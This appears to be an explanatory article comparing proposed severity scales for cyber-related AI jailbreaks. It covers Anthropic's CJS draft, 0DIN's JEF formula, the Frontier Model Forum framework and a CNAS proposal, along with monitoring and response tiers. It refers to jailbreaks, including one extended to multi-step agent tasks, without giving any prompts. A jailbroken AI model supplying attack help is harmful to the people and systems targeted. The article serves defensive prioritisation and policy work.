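Anthropic concluded that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. Both will probably continue to need one. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show that such prompts are easy to find or that they all do serious damage, so developers still have to identify the dangerous ones.

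Computer security has a model for this in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of something similar for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
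| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or methods |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

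Adding the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were four times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 64 ($4^3$) times as serious as a low one.

The capability gain axis depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while the ease of weaponisation axis depends on how much prompting expertise the attacker needs, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 suspected vulnerabilities and only five are real, the attacker still needs an expert's judgement to identify the real ones.

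The draft treats a capability gain of zero as decisive. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known it is. For any other jailbreak, the provisional level is a minimum, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The model produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
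- Developers have no way to fix the jailbreak soon.
- Attackers could combine it with other unfixed jailbreaks to do more damage.

A developer may not lower a rating after the scores are totalled. But a developer that grades its own model can get much the same result by giving a low score for capability gain.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would probably have scored zero for capability gain and been rated CJS-0. Officials who distrusted that evidence would have disputed the score, but the dispute would have been about whether other available models or tools can do the same thing, which testers can check.

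### Log4Shell as an example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the widely used Java logging component Log4j. Attackers could take control of a vulnerable server by getting it to log specially written text. In the draft's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw, either in December 2021, when it became public, or today.

| | December 2021 | Today |
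|---|---|---|
| Other tools that can find the flaw | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | Above zero | Zero |
| The other three axes | Count towards the total | Not scored |
| Result | A higher level, which reviewers may raise | CJS-0 |

In the 2021 case, if the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, and its total might be low. But Log4Shell was then an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, which is one of the draft's reasons for raising a rating.

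The model does the same thing on both dates, and only the alternatives have changed. A CJS rating therefore needs a date, and developers should reassess an old jailbreak before relying on its rating. The moving baseline also means that if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of its competitors' models become less severe on this scale, even though attackers as a group have gained abilities.

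### 0DIN's formula

An earlier scoring system took a different approach. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, built its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) to compare jailbreak methods by severity, flexibility and real-world impact, as 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* explains. The score runs from 0 to 10:

$$\text{JEF} = 10\,(0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.30\,RT + 0.30\,FD)$$

- $BV$ is the share of AI vendors whose models the method breaks.
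- $BM$ is the share of models it breaks.
- $RT$ is the share of harmful subjects to which an attacker can redirect it.
- $FD$ is the average fidelity, or quality, of the harmful output.

In the example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a method breaks models from three of five vendors and seven of ten models in all. It works on two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

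The formula doesn't account for whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. A method that made every model give complete answers on every subject would score 10, even if all the answers were in a public library. The score would be at most 3.65 if the method worked on only one of the ten models and for only one subject, even if that model could plan attacks that no other tool could. JEF is therefore more useful for finding techniques that many developers need to fix than for deciding whether one jailbreak is an emergency.

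### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is also limited to cyber jailbreaks. The Forum is inviting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It scores four components from 0 to 3:

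| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | About as capable in cyberattacks as a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
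| Ease of discovery | Takes very costly computation, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a lower and an upper limit on it. Tom's Hardware uses the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals can already buy such attacks, so a jailbreak that provides one may give them no new capability. If the jailbreak is on a public forum and a novice can use it, it might score 0, 0, 3 and 3. That total of 6 out of 12 would suggest a medium rating, but the zero for capability gain caps the rating below medium.

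The four components closely follow Anthropic's axes, and both proposals compare a jailbreak with whatever tools exist at the time. The main changes are in how the scores work:

- The top capability score is now 3 instead of 4, and its definition has changed. Anthropic compared the output with experts' work, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with one that has no safeguards.
- Capability gain now limits the final rating at every level. In the July draft, it had this special role only at zero.
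- A low discovery score now depends on the attacker's costs and access. Anthropic's draft also gave a zero when a trusted reporter kept the technique secret, so a leak could raise the score overnight.
- The Forum states that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless. It means that developers should deal with it through their usual policies and security ratings.

The new definition of the top score could be hard to apply because it compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, while the bottom score compares it with existing tools. A thoroughly jailbroken weak model may fit both definitions, since it can be as capable as the version without safeguards yet no better than free tools. The comparison with existing tools should presumably take priority, or weak models would get high ratings for ordinary output.

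Cost is easier to measure. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. Estimates like these could support a discovery score.

The Forum's scale also has wider backing, since OpenAI was a founding member along with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. But it still faces an objection that Resilient Cyber raised to Anthropic's proposal, which is that the companies that make the models would control the scale used to rate their failures. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that OWASP project and so has an interest too, but the objection is still reasonable, particularly because so much depends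 on one score that the developer is usually best placed to estimate.

### What CNAS proposed for government

CNAS published its proposals on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It considers jailbreaks inevitable and wants the US government to set up a standing process for handling them, run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would meet AI developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They would also receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from different companies, and decide when it is safe to publish them.

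CNAS would have the agencies judge each jailbreak on four axes of its own:

- **Universality:** whether it works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single message, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting content is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
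- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Depth is the most useful axis to add. The UK institute's testers, for instance, had a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked on single questions within hours, but they needed days to extend it to multi-step agent tasks. The two industry scales partly capture this difference in their scores for attacker effort, but neither has a separate axis for it.

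The agencies would then choose a response to match the risk. They could have the developer patch one jailbreak, correct the safeguards more broadly, limit access to people with verified identities, or cut off public access. In June the government chose to restrict access by nationality, but Anthropic could not verify nationality, so it had to shut down access completely. Developers need identity checks in place before an emergency, or governments will have no option between a patch and a suspension.

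Testing across companies would also have helped, because officials could have learned before issuing the order that weaker models produced the same results. They might still have restricted Fable 5 for fear of what else the technique could do, but they would have known that this was the question left to answer.

### From a rating to a response time

A severity rating is useful to an operator only if it changes what happens next. When Anthropic proposed its scale, it said it would begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as staff confirmed that a jailbreak belonged in the most severe class. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The following table shows how an operator could set a response for every level, using the tools it already has.

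| Rating | Possible response |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Keep the prompt as a test case and leave any fix to a routine update |
| CJS-1 or CJS-2 | Add examples to the next retraining, and release a signature if the jailbreak has a fixed template |
| CJS-3 | Release a signature the same day, search stored traffic and start retraining at once |
| CJS-4 | Block the technique immediately, even with a crude rule, and restrict features or access if that isn't enough |

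The rating also helps determine how many false alarms are acceptable. If an emergency rule wrongly blocked one in 1,000 coding requests, and users sent 10 million a day, it would block 20,000 harmless requests over two days. That may be acceptable to stop a critical jailbreak while a better classifier is in training, but it would be hard to justify for a low-rated one.

### What a rating leaves out

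Neither industry scale scores how often people use a jailbreak. Discoverability and ease of use describe only how readily someone could use it. CVSS likewise doesn't score how often attackers exploit a software flaw. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal deadlines for fixing flaws on CVSS scores. It also cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

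Security teams can now fill the gap with other sources, including a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber says EPSS can let an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the work that prioritising by CVSS requires.

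For jailbreaks, the best evidence of use comes from monitoring. With a signature for each reported technique, an operator can run a retrospective search. Suppose it does this for two jailbreaks and finds the following:

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | High | Medium |
| Confirmed attempts in the past 30 days | 0 | 400 |
| Accounts that tried it | 0 | 60 |
| Accounts that received a harmful reply | 0 | 15 |

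The operator would deal with A first if it considered only severity. Given these counts, it should probably start blocking B immediately, since it already has a working signature for B, and then have its engineers work on a lasting fix for A. Finding no matches for A is only weak reassurance, because the search covers only stored traffic and can miss reworded versions.

Attackers' actual use of a jailbreak does affect Anthropic's planned response in extreme cases. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banking systems. But none of the four scores measures actual use, so staff have to learn about it from monitoring or outside reports.

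Ratings also leave out what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique may only embarrass the owner of a customer-service chatbot, but could do real damage through an agent that controls a company's servers. According to Kumari, Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, instead of by the technique alone. The company that deploys the model has to make this adjustment, since the developer may not know what the model can access. Resilient Cyber expects most companies to skip it, as they did with CVSS.

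Each developer can count attempts only in its own traffic, and a jailbreak that is rare on one service may be common on another. To estimate how widely attackers use a technique, developers would have to share their counts along with the signatures that produced them.
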